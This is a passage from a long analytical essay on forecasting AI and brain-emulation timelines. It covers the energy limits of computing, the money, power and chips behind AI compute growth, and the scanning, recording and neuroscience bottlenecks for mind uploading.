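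20 × 2.87 × 10^−21 = 5.7 × 10^−20 joules per operation

That allows 1.7 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 12 million times what the H100 achieves. A real computer would need more than the minimum energy, and Ho and colleagues expect reliable storage of a bit to take 10 to 100 times as much.

### How much power an emulation would need

Power is the number of operations per second divided by the number of operations per joule. An emulation that needs 10^22 FLOP/s would draw this much on H100s:

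10^22 / (1.4 × 10^12) = 7.1 × 10^9 watts, or 7.1 gigawatts

The same calculation for four levels of detail gives:

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | H100 efficiency | Floor for present technology | Landauer's limit, 20 bits per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 710 kilowatts | 3.4 kilowatts | 0.06 watts |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 7.1 gigawatts | 34 megawatts | 570 watts |
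| Metabolome | 10^25 | 7,100 gigawatts | 34 gigawatts | 570 kilowatts |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 7.1 × 10^30 watts | 3.4 × 10^28 watts | 5.7 × 10^23 watts |

These figures leave out cooling and assume that 16-bit numbers are precise enough. A human brain runs on about 20 watts.

A research project can already afford the power to emulate a brain at the level of spiking neurons. An emulation at the level of electrophysiology would need about as much electricity as seven of today's largest AI data centres, which Epoch AI describes as approaching a gigawatt each. Emulating the metabolome would take about twice the world's electricity production. Simulating every molecule on H100s would take the output of about 19,000 Suns, and even at Landauer's limit it would take 0.15% of the Sun's output.

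Sandberg combined energy trends with the random scenarios in his emulation model and got a similar spread. In most scenarios, the first emulation used far more energy than a brain, and in some it used more than the world's electricity production. In scenarios where neuroscience took a long time and chips kept improving, emulations could run on very little power.

### Reversible computing and the ultimate bounds

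Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. Suppose a circuit replaces two numbers, a and b, with a and a + b. Anyone can recover b by subtraction, so the circuit has erased nothing and need not dissipate the minimum energy set by the limit. A reversible computer would use only steps like this. It would have to store intermediate results and later undo them, and it would have to move charge slowly to avoid wasting energy.

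Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2008 that the best reversible circuits still used about 100 times the theoretical minimum energy. Ho and colleagues left reversible computing out of their estimate because it would require a substantial redesign of chips.

Cooling the computer is a less promising way around the limit. Sandberg notes that going from 300 K to 3 K lowers the minimum energy only a hundredfold, and that the refrigerator also needs energy. Even a perfect refrigerator would use 99 joules to move each joule of heat from 3 K to 300 K, which cancels the whole gain.

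Quantum mechanics and relativity would still limit reversible computers, though these limits are extremely remote. In 1962 Hans Bremermann divided the energy in a kilogram of matter by Planck's constant, h, and got a maximum of about 10^50 bits per second. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states per second, or about 6 × 10^33 per joule. Their bound depends on the energy a computer contains, which it need not use up.

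In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) applied physical bounds to a one-kilogram computer that turns all its mass into energy. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) gives his result as 10^51 operations per second on 10^31 bits. Lloyd warned that nobody may ever reach these limits and that some of the designs, such as a computer made from a black hole, may be impossible to build.

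He also considered a computer that stores each bit in a single atom. Sandberg puts its speed at up to 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. At that rate, a molecule-by-molecule emulation would need a computer weighing at least a tonne, even if each of its 10^43 floating-point operations took only one elementary step.

### Converting headroom into years

The date formula also shows how long a trend can continue before it meets a limit. Counted in doublings, the result for present chip technology is:

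log2(207) = 7.7 doublings

7.7 × 2 = 15 years

Counting from the H100's release in 2022, energy efficiency would reach each limit in these years:

| Limit | Improvement left | Doublings | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present chip technology | 207-fold | 7.7 | 2037 | 2043 |
| Landauer's limit with a 100-fold margin for reliability | 120,000-fold | 17 | 2056 | 2068 |
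| Landauer's limit | 12 million-fold | 24 | 2069 | 2086 |

An error of one standard deviation in the 207-fold estimate moves the corresponding date by only five or six years. The dates assume steady exponential growth up to the limit. Progress would more likely slow beforehand, as on an S-curve, so a forecaster should expect growth to fall below the exponential trend earlier than the dates in the table.

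Slower progress also postpones the limits. Frank (2002), in *The Physical Limits of Computing*, wrote that many fundamental limits were "only a few decades away". The 24 doublings to Landauer's limit would take 35 years at the doubling time of 1.5 years that held until 2000, but they take 64 years at a doubling time of 2.7 years.

Performance per dollar also has a ceiling, as long as electricity costs money. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the chip were free, computing would be about 11 times cheaper. If it were also 207 times as energy-efficient, computing would be about 2,200 times cheaper, which is 11 doublings, or 19 years at the current rate. Beyond that, the price of computing on present technology could fall only if electricity got cheaper.

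### Do the limits bind in time to matter?

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) accused believers in the singularity of extending Moore's law indefinitely, even though the chip industry had always expected the trend to reach physical limits. He wrote that the industry wondered nervously whether nanotechnology could prolong the trend, while believers assumed that it could.

Nordmann's first charge is too broad. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, and Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that exponential trends in computing "will presumably break at some point". Nordmann gave no date for a break, and the fastest supercomputer has become about 2,000 times faster since his article appeared. His second charge is stronger. If the estimates above are right, any forecast that needs large gains in efficiency after about 2040 depends on a successor to present chips arriving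 on time. Kurzweil, Sandberg and Bostrom all rely on earlier changes of technology as grounds for expecting one.

Nordmann was writing about the limits of chip manufacturing, but others in this dispute mean the limits of physics itself. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that the universe contains many fundamental limits, and Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* by quoting his own longer list of them. A forecaster cannot tell from such a list when any of the limits will matter.

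Erdil and Besiroglu, who helped estimate the 207-fold limit, think fundamental limits are too distant to matter this century. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), they consider it very unlikely that physical limits would prevent AI from raising economic growth above 30% a year. They calculate that fundamental limits would allow 10^40 floating-point operations a year on Earth, enough for 10^17 virtual workers.

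At Landauer's limit, with 20 erased bits per operation, that much computing would take about as much power as humanity uses now, but at the floor for present chips it would take about six times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The conclusion depends on far fewer workers, however. Even at the floor for present chips, 1% of present human energy use would run about 18 billion workers.

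Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, take a similar position for Google DeepMind. They cite Lloyd's estimate that Moore's law cannot last past 2250 and a looser limit of 600 years from Krauss and Starkman. Because both limits are so distant, they expect no meaningful effect on when AI will match highly skilled people at non-physical tasks. That is reasonable, but a forecaster can't use such distant limits to predict what will happen to silicon chips in the 2040s.

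Erdil and Besiroglu also point to the brain as evidence that human-level thinking needs little energy. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it is about 36 times as efficient as an H100. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) assumes 10^16 calculations per second on 10 watts, which would make the brain about 700 times as efficient. The paper concludes that physics permits an affordable device with the brain's computing power, but that going far beyond human performance on conventional computers would take a great deal of energy.

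Sandberg and Bostrom accept that such efficiency is possible, because brains achieve it, but leave open whether people can build comparable hardware cheaply enough. The brain is also better evidence for AI than for emulation, which may need far more computing.

The economist Robin Hanson objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias, to the idea that physical limits permanently stop costs from falling. He was responding to the S-curves in Sandberg's model, many of which level off before computing is cheap enough for emulation. Hanson found it easy to believe that costs would fall more slowly, but very hard to believe that they would soon stop falling forever while artificial computing still cost much more than biological brains. Sandberg concedes in his later version that a limit on hardware need not limit what a rich society can afford.

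*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that power, cooling and construction could hold AI back well before fundamental physical limits do. In its model, if the available computing is twice what human-level AI requires, a shortage delays superintelligence but not human-level AI. If it is three-quarters of the requirement, the shortage delays both.

Whether physical limits undermine a forecast therefore depends on how much computing it requires and at what price. An AI that needs 10^15 FLOP/s can already run on about 700 watts. The 2008 roadmap's date of 2068 for a 10^22 FLOP/s emulation is more doubtful, because it assumes a computer that costs $1 million. At the minimum energy use for present technology and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that computer would use about $30 million of electricity a year. The roadmap gives dates of 2111 and 2201 for an emulation of every molecule,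 but a conventional computer would need at least three million times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth to run one.

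## The money, energy and labour behind a trend

A trend can slow long before it reaches a physical limit. If each step takes more researchers, money or electricity than the one before, the trend continues at the same rate only as long as those inputs keep growing. A graph of the output alone does not show this dependence.

### More researchers for every doubling

Economists have measured this for Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two numbers:

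growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. To estimate the number of researchers, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* divides what semiconductor firms and their equipment suppliers spent on research by the average wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier draft of the paper.

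At that rate, each two-year doubling takes about 14% more research than the last. Suppose chip firms stop adding researchers, and the work keeps getting harder as density rises. The next doubling takes two years, and each later one takes 14% longer than the one before. A thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, then takes:

2 × (1.14^10 − 1) / 0.14 = 39 years

If research staff kept growing as before, it would take 20. A forecaster with only the density figures would see no sign of the coming delay.

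Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chip density has doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added over 30 million times as much density as the first. Measured that way, researchers have become vastly more productive, and it is odd to expect steady percentage growth by default. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help someone extrapolating an exponential trend, who has already assumed steady percentage growth and needs to know how much money, energy and labour it requires.

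The 18-fold figure may be too high, because chip firms also spend research money on goals other than density, such as lower power use. Bloom and colleagues found the same general pattern across a range of industries, and Nintil describes a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that found it outside the United States.

Chip factories have become more expensive too. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a leading factory doubles every four years. At that rate, Bostrom's 1998 figure of $2 billion would grow to about $256 billion by 2026. Actual costs have risen much more slowly. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in 2024 that three factories in Arizona would cost more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each, which implies a doubling roughly every seven and a half years. The industry still spends heavily, and TSMC alone planned to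 spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

### What the growth in AI training consists of

The computing used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, by Epoch AI's estimate. For comparison, human genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year at its fastest. Epoch AI also split the growth for leading models since 2018 into three factors:

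| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.7-fold | 1.5 to 1.9 | about 40% |
| Length of training | 1.5-fold | 1.4 to 1.7 | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.4-fold | 1.4 to 1.5 | about 27% |

Multiplied together, these give 3.6-fold growth a year. The direct estimate for the same models is 4.2-fold. The two differ because Epoch AI lacks some figures for some models.

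This split does not show how much of the growth came from spending, because a faster chip may also cost more. The number of chips times the speed of each one grew 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year, so spending on chips must have grown about 1.8-fold a year (2.4 / 1.3). Only about a fifth of the growth in training compute therefore came from cheaper computing, the part that resembles Moore's law, and the rest came from spending more and training for longer. The share from cheaper computing would still be less than a third at the faster rate of 49% a year measured since 2023.

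Training time is likely to stop growing first. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile, and expects training runs for leading models to reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, yearly growth would fall from 3.6-fold to 2.4-fold, and a tenfold increase would take 2.7 years instead of 1.8. Developers could make up the difference by spending even more on chips.

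Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed models after early 2025, so the most recent evidence comes from chip sales and construction. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months. These rates equal yearly growth of 3.3-fold in computing and 2.3-fold in power, so about 70% of the growth in computing capacity came from using more electricity and 30% from using it more efficiently.

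### When spending stops tripling

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on computing and triples that every year. Its spending reaches $1 trillion after:

log(1,000) / log(3) = 6.3 years

Another 6.3 years of tripling would bring spending to $1,000 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. Long before then, growth in spending has to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy, and growth in the computing it buys has to slow too.

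To see the effect on a forecast date, suppose that computing per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year. While spending triples each year, the computing the company buys annually grows 4.2-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes 1.6 years. If spending then stays at $1 trillion a year, computing grows only 1.4-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes 6.8 years.

Suppose the technology needs a million times as much computing as the company buys today. If the trend continued unchanged, the company would reach that level in 9.6 years. But its spending can rise only a thousandfold, from $1 billion to $1 trillion. Better chips have to supply the remaining thousandfold increase, which takes 6.8 years for each factor of ten, so the wait is 20.5 years.

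| Increase in computing needed | Spending triples for ever | Spending stops at $1 trillion | Spending stops at $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 4.8 years | 4.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 100,000-fold | 8.0 years | 13.7 years | 8.0 years |
| Millionfold | 9.6 years | 20.5 years | 13.7 years |
| 100-millionfold | 12.8 years | 34.2 years | 27.4 years |

If spending reaches its ceiling before a requirement is met, the speed at which it got there does not affect the date. Had the company quadrupled its spending each year instead of tripling it, the millionfold increase would still take 20.5 years. A forecaster estimating when a distant requirement will be met should therefore focus more on the spending ceiling and the rate at which chips improve than on the current growth rate of spending.

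The largest AI companies are already well past the start of this example. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. If its spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it will reach $1 trillion a year in 2.3 years. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If that spending keeps tripling each year, it will reach $1 trillion a year in 2.7 years.

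For a while, these companies can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the two together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold, their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require world spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It concludes that this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

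*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes a similar slowdown in its forecast of AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI agents fail at it more than half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, task length depends on training computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing. Slower growth in computing therefore slows both factors, and if computing grows at half its former rate, so does task length (on a logarithmic scale). Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, agents that complete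 month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than on the straight trend. The second delay is longer because the higher success rate requires more progress, and more of that progress falls in the slow period.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of computing. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in task length, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this result decisive, and a good fit over four powers of ten is easy to get. The more important assumption is that computing, not labour, limits research on algorithms. If AI systems could find better algorithms without much more computing, the delays would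 shrink. Nobody can check the forecast yet, because the projected slowdown is still more than a year away.

### Power, chips, data and capital

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is the most detailed attempt to work out which input will run short first. For each input, Epoch AI projected the supply from companies' expansion plans and past growth, estimated how much one developer could get, and calculated the largest training run that amount would allow, measured in total floating-point operations (FLOP).

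| Constraint | Supply for one training run by 2030 | Largest run in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 to 45 gigawatts across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | the equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (small pieces of text, images or sound) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between processing steps | set by the speed of chips and networks | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

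Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times its estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

The power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained in 2024 using 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that, and training to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

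27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 = about 6 gigawatts

On the supply side, it assumed that US data centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90. Uses other than AI would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one run:

30 × 0.33 × 0.8 = about 8 gigawatts

The margin is small, and the figure of 30 gigawatts is sensitive to growth assumptions because it is the difference between two larger numbers. If total capacity grew 20% a year instead of 15%, it would reach about 119 gigawatts, and the amount left for AI would nearly double. This is partly why the top of Epoch AI's range for power is more than 20 times the bottom.

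A later projection also suggested that power could become a constraint. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months. If that continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

### How the forecasts had fared by late 2026

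The power capacity of AI data centres has grown faster than Epoch AI's central projection, which had capacity in North America growing 47% a year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023. That gives about 9.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026. By May 2026, some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. Together, the two companies would then have about as much as Epoch AI had projected for all of North America, though some of their capacity may be on other continents.

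The supply of chips is also on course. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027. Yet chips are scarce, because demand has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models grows 3.4-fold a year, while use grows about tenfold. The figure for use is very uncertain, but the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30% in early 2026, which also suggests that demand is outgrowing supply. Late deliveries have reduced spending too. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 investment by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with capacity.

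Capital has become tighter, as forecasters predicted. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. Their capital spending grew 70% a year and the cash from their operations grew 23%, so spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. CFi.CN's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) reports that in that quarter the four largest cloud companies together spent $25 billion more than their operations brought in. The method was less accurate for Meta alone. Epoch AI's trend had Meta's spending overtaking its operating cash in the third quarter of 2027, but *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported the change a year earlier.

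Companies that spend more than they earn can still borrow. Five of the largest had raised $255 billion from investors by June 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was under $9 billion, and concluded that financing was unlikely to be what limits AI compute in the near term.

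This evidence is weaker than it appears, because Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion that investors committed for them. Lenders charged 8.5% on the rest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. The deal shows that lenders trust Broadcom, which can guarantee only a limited amount of debt. The Information disagrees with Epoch AI and calls capital the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the 8 gigawatts in Epoch AI's power estimate would cost up to $400 billion.

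Longer lead times may also slow the growth of computing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Renting chips takes almost no time, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want to see results from one stage before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate. OpenAI's computing was then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that it would reach $1 trillion around 2030 at that rate, but around 2035 with the delays. The slowdown has not appeared so far, and OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing threefold a year.

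The supply of data has not been tested in a comparable way. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 update from Epoch AI, still included data among the inputs that could keep growing on trend until 2030. Epoch AI thought that a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, or a shortage of chips or energy was more likely to slow AI down than a shortage of data.

### Will resources keep up with demand?

Defenders of the trend reply that none of these inputs is fixed, because investors will pay for more power stations and factories if computing is valuable enough. Recent spending supports them. Analysts' consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, The Next Web (2026) reports. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Customers are paying too, and by May 2026 Anthropic's annualised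 revenue had passed $47 billion, about five times its level five months earlier, according to Epoch AI.

Analysts now expect spending growth to slow soon. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, spending rises from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. After the errors of 2026, this forecast is poor evidence of when growth will stop. A stronger reason to expect growth to stop is the size of the spending relative to the economy. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US output in early 2026, and five more years of 70% growth would bring it to 20% of today's output. Spending could stay on trend that long only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

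AI might do that by taking over research. Bloom and colleagues found that progress takes ever more researchers. Companies can copy software far faster than they can train people. Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom and colleagues' estimates to work out the conditions under which AI would make growth accelerate. In the US economy as a whole, a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. If AI could replace human workers in general, growth would accelerate as long as 1% more machines and AI workers raised output by more than 0.68%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this plausible, but warn that land, energy and capital could still hold growth back.

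*Recursive Criticality* adds that a larger research budget can speed up progress without making it self-sustaining. Progress becomes self-sustaining only if each improvement in AI raises research productivity by more than the growing difficulty of the work lowers it.

Chips are a much easier target than the whole economy. Research effort had to grow only about 7% a year to sustain Moore's law, so AI systems that could do the work of chip researchers would soon remove any shortage of researchers. The AI systems would still need factories to test and produce their designs. If a new factory takes four to five years to build, most chips made before 2031 will come from factories that companies have already built or started.

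## Mind uploading: what computing trends leave out

Cheaper computing helps a brain emulation project only if the project has a brain model to run. Modeling a particular person's brain would require a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity, and rules for how its neurons respond and change. All three have improved, but none has followed the computing trend.

### The dated forecasts

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, worked out in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989) how a project could map all the wiring of a human brain. He assumed that computing and electronics would keep improving at least a hundredfold per decade and did not count on any other breakthrough. The project would cut the brain into 70,000 sections, each a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and photograph them with 1,000 electron microscopes over three years. He estimated that this would cost less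 than $1 billion within one to two decades, between 1999 and 2009.

Nobody has come close to imaging a whole human brain in the detail uploading would need. The largest piece imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). It contains about 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons.

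Computing improved at roughly the rate Merkle assumed, but microscopes did not become as fast as his plan required. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, which estimated that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to image a mouse brain, or about 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume, so at the same speed Merkle's 1,000 microscopes would take about 270 years instead of three.

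Merkle thought the software was a harder problem. It would have to trace each neuron from one image to the next, and nobody had yet got a computer to do this without human help. He argued that it must be possible, because researchers could do it by eye, but admitted that he could not tell from this whether developing the software would take a few years or a few centuries.

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told a TED conference that it was possible to build a simulated human brain within ten years. By 2019 nobody had done so. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), Blue Brain focused on a single column of cortex, using data from 15,000 experiments, mainly on rats. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to found, began in 2013 with a similar goal and ended in 2023 without emulating a human brain.

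In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says Kurzweil's 2005 book argues that people will be able to upload their brains by about 2045. Aaronson thought this might be possible in a century, but less likely than its supporters suppose. According to Live Science's *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil again started from the amount of computing needed to simulate a brain when he later spoke at a conference about 2045.

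### The scan, the recordings and the rules

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes.

Correcting the tracing of neurons, which researchers call proofreading, takes the most labour. Schons gives 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron. Proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take more than 20 million working years, even at half an hour each. A finished map would still leave out most of the brain's chemistry. Electron microscope images show a neuron's shape but little about its receptors and ion channels, which affect how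 strong its connections are and how easily it fires.

Researchers have to record activity while the brain is alive. Electrodes can detect individual spikes, but usually from no more than a few thousand neurons. Calcium imaging, which uses neurons genetically altered to glow when active, can follow about a million neurons in a mouse but is too slow to pick out every spike. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see individual cells. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a roundworm's neurons.

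Schons compares recording methods by multiplying the number of neurons recorded by the number of times each is measured per second. In the 1980s, electrodes recorded about five neurons 200 times a second, which is 1,000 measurements a second. Imaging now records a million neurons about 20 times a second, which is 20 million measurements a second. Measuring every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would require 17.2 trillion measurements a second, 860,000 times the current imaging rate.

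The date formula works for this trend too. Recording capacity rose by 4.3 powers of ten in about 40 years, a decade time of 9.3 years. The remaining gap is 5.9 powers of ten:

9.3 × 5.9 = 55 years

That gives dates of about 2081 for a human brain and about 2052 for a mouse brain. The trend is weak because it rests on only two data points, and the human date is probably too early, because electrodes damage the tissue they pass through and light does not reach deep into a large brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

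The rules for a neuron are equations with adjustable numbers, such as how quickly the neuron recovers after firing and how strong each synapse is. A fairly simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 of these numbers. At 10,000 per neuron, a model of a human brain would need almost 10^15, and researchers would have to measure them or infer them from other data. They would also need rules for learning, since synapses form, strengthen, weaken and disappear over a lifetime.

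A wiring map does not contain these rules. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in a worm's head and measured how signals travelled across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

| What an emulation needs | Best so far | A whole human brain |
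|---|---|---|
| Wiring map | A fruit fly's central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons in 0.054 mm³ | 86 billion neurons in about 1.35 million mm³ |
| Recordings | About 1 million mouse neurons, 20 times a second | 86 billion neurons, about 200 times a second |
| Rules | Models that reproduce a few behaviours of worms and flies | Rules for every type of neuron, including how it changes with learning |

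Neuroscientists disagree about how much a scan could reveal by itself. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories are stored mainly in the pattern and strength of connections. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that an emulation built from a preserved brain's structure, plus recordings from other animals of the same species, could in theory reproduce the original animal's long-term memories. With recordings from the original animal, the median rose to 62%. The survey invited two groups, and no more than about one in eight people in either group responded, so these figures may not represent the field.

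### A model in which the slowest part sets the date

Sandberg included these needs in the 2014 simulation that gave a median date of 2064. Each scenario had separate dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience, and an emulation arrived on the latest of the three.

- **Hardware:** He chose the level of detail at random, centred on the electrical state of each part of a neuron, give or take one level. The budget was between $1 million and $1 billion. Hardware was ready when that budget could buy enough computing.
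- **Scanning:** Large-scale research began at a random time within the next 30 years. Scanning then took about a decade, with a standard deviation of ten years. He based this on projects such as the mapping of the human genome.
- **Neuroscience:** Learning to turn a scan into a working model began at the same time as scanning, but its duration was much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

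If hardware is ready in 2040, scanning in 2045 and neuroscience in 2070, brain emulation becomes possible in 2070. Having the hardware ten years earlier would not change that date.

Uploading needs computing, scanning and neuroscience all to be ready, which also makes its date later than any one of them suggests. If each has a 50% chance of being ready by 2060 and they are independent, the chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight. The effect is weaker in Sandberg's model because scanning and neuroscience start together.

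Hardware came last in 56% of his scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When he used Nordhaus's older computing data, neuroscience came last in 51%, hardware in 32% and scanning in 17%. The most common bottleneck therefore depended on which record of past computer prices he used.

How much warning people would get depends on which advance comes last. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated small animals and will be waiting for computers powerful enough for a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of little visible progress, and computers might by then be cheap enough to run many emulations at once.

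Sandberg warned readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines "the author's own guesses". For example, under his assumptions scanning is ready around 2040 on average, so it rarely comes last. If he had allowed 40 years for scanning instead of ten, the 8% would have been much higher. He also set no limit on what a scan could cost.

The neuroscience estimate has even less support. Sandberg thought nobody could predict how long this work would take until researchers knew what kind of problem it was, and he also assumed that the problem has a solution.

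### Small brains as a test

If computing power alone determined when emulations arrive, researchers would have emulated the smallest brains long ago. The roundworm *C. elegans*, for example, has only about 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes up to 4 million FLOP/s, so 300 such neurons would need up to 1.2 billion FLOP/s, about a millionth of what the Roadrunner supercomputer provided in 2008. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simpler neurons.

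The wiring map of the worm C. elegans dates from 1986. A forecaster who looked only at wiring and computing would have expected an emulated worm by about 1990, but there still isn't a faithful one.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl, but its nervous system sends signals to the body without getting any back. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues introduced BAAIWorm, which adds this feedback. Its simulated worm senses its surroundings and moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. The model includes only 136 of the worm's neurons, and the researchers checked only five of them against direct electrical recordings. They adjusted the synapses' properties until the network's activity resembled a real worm's.

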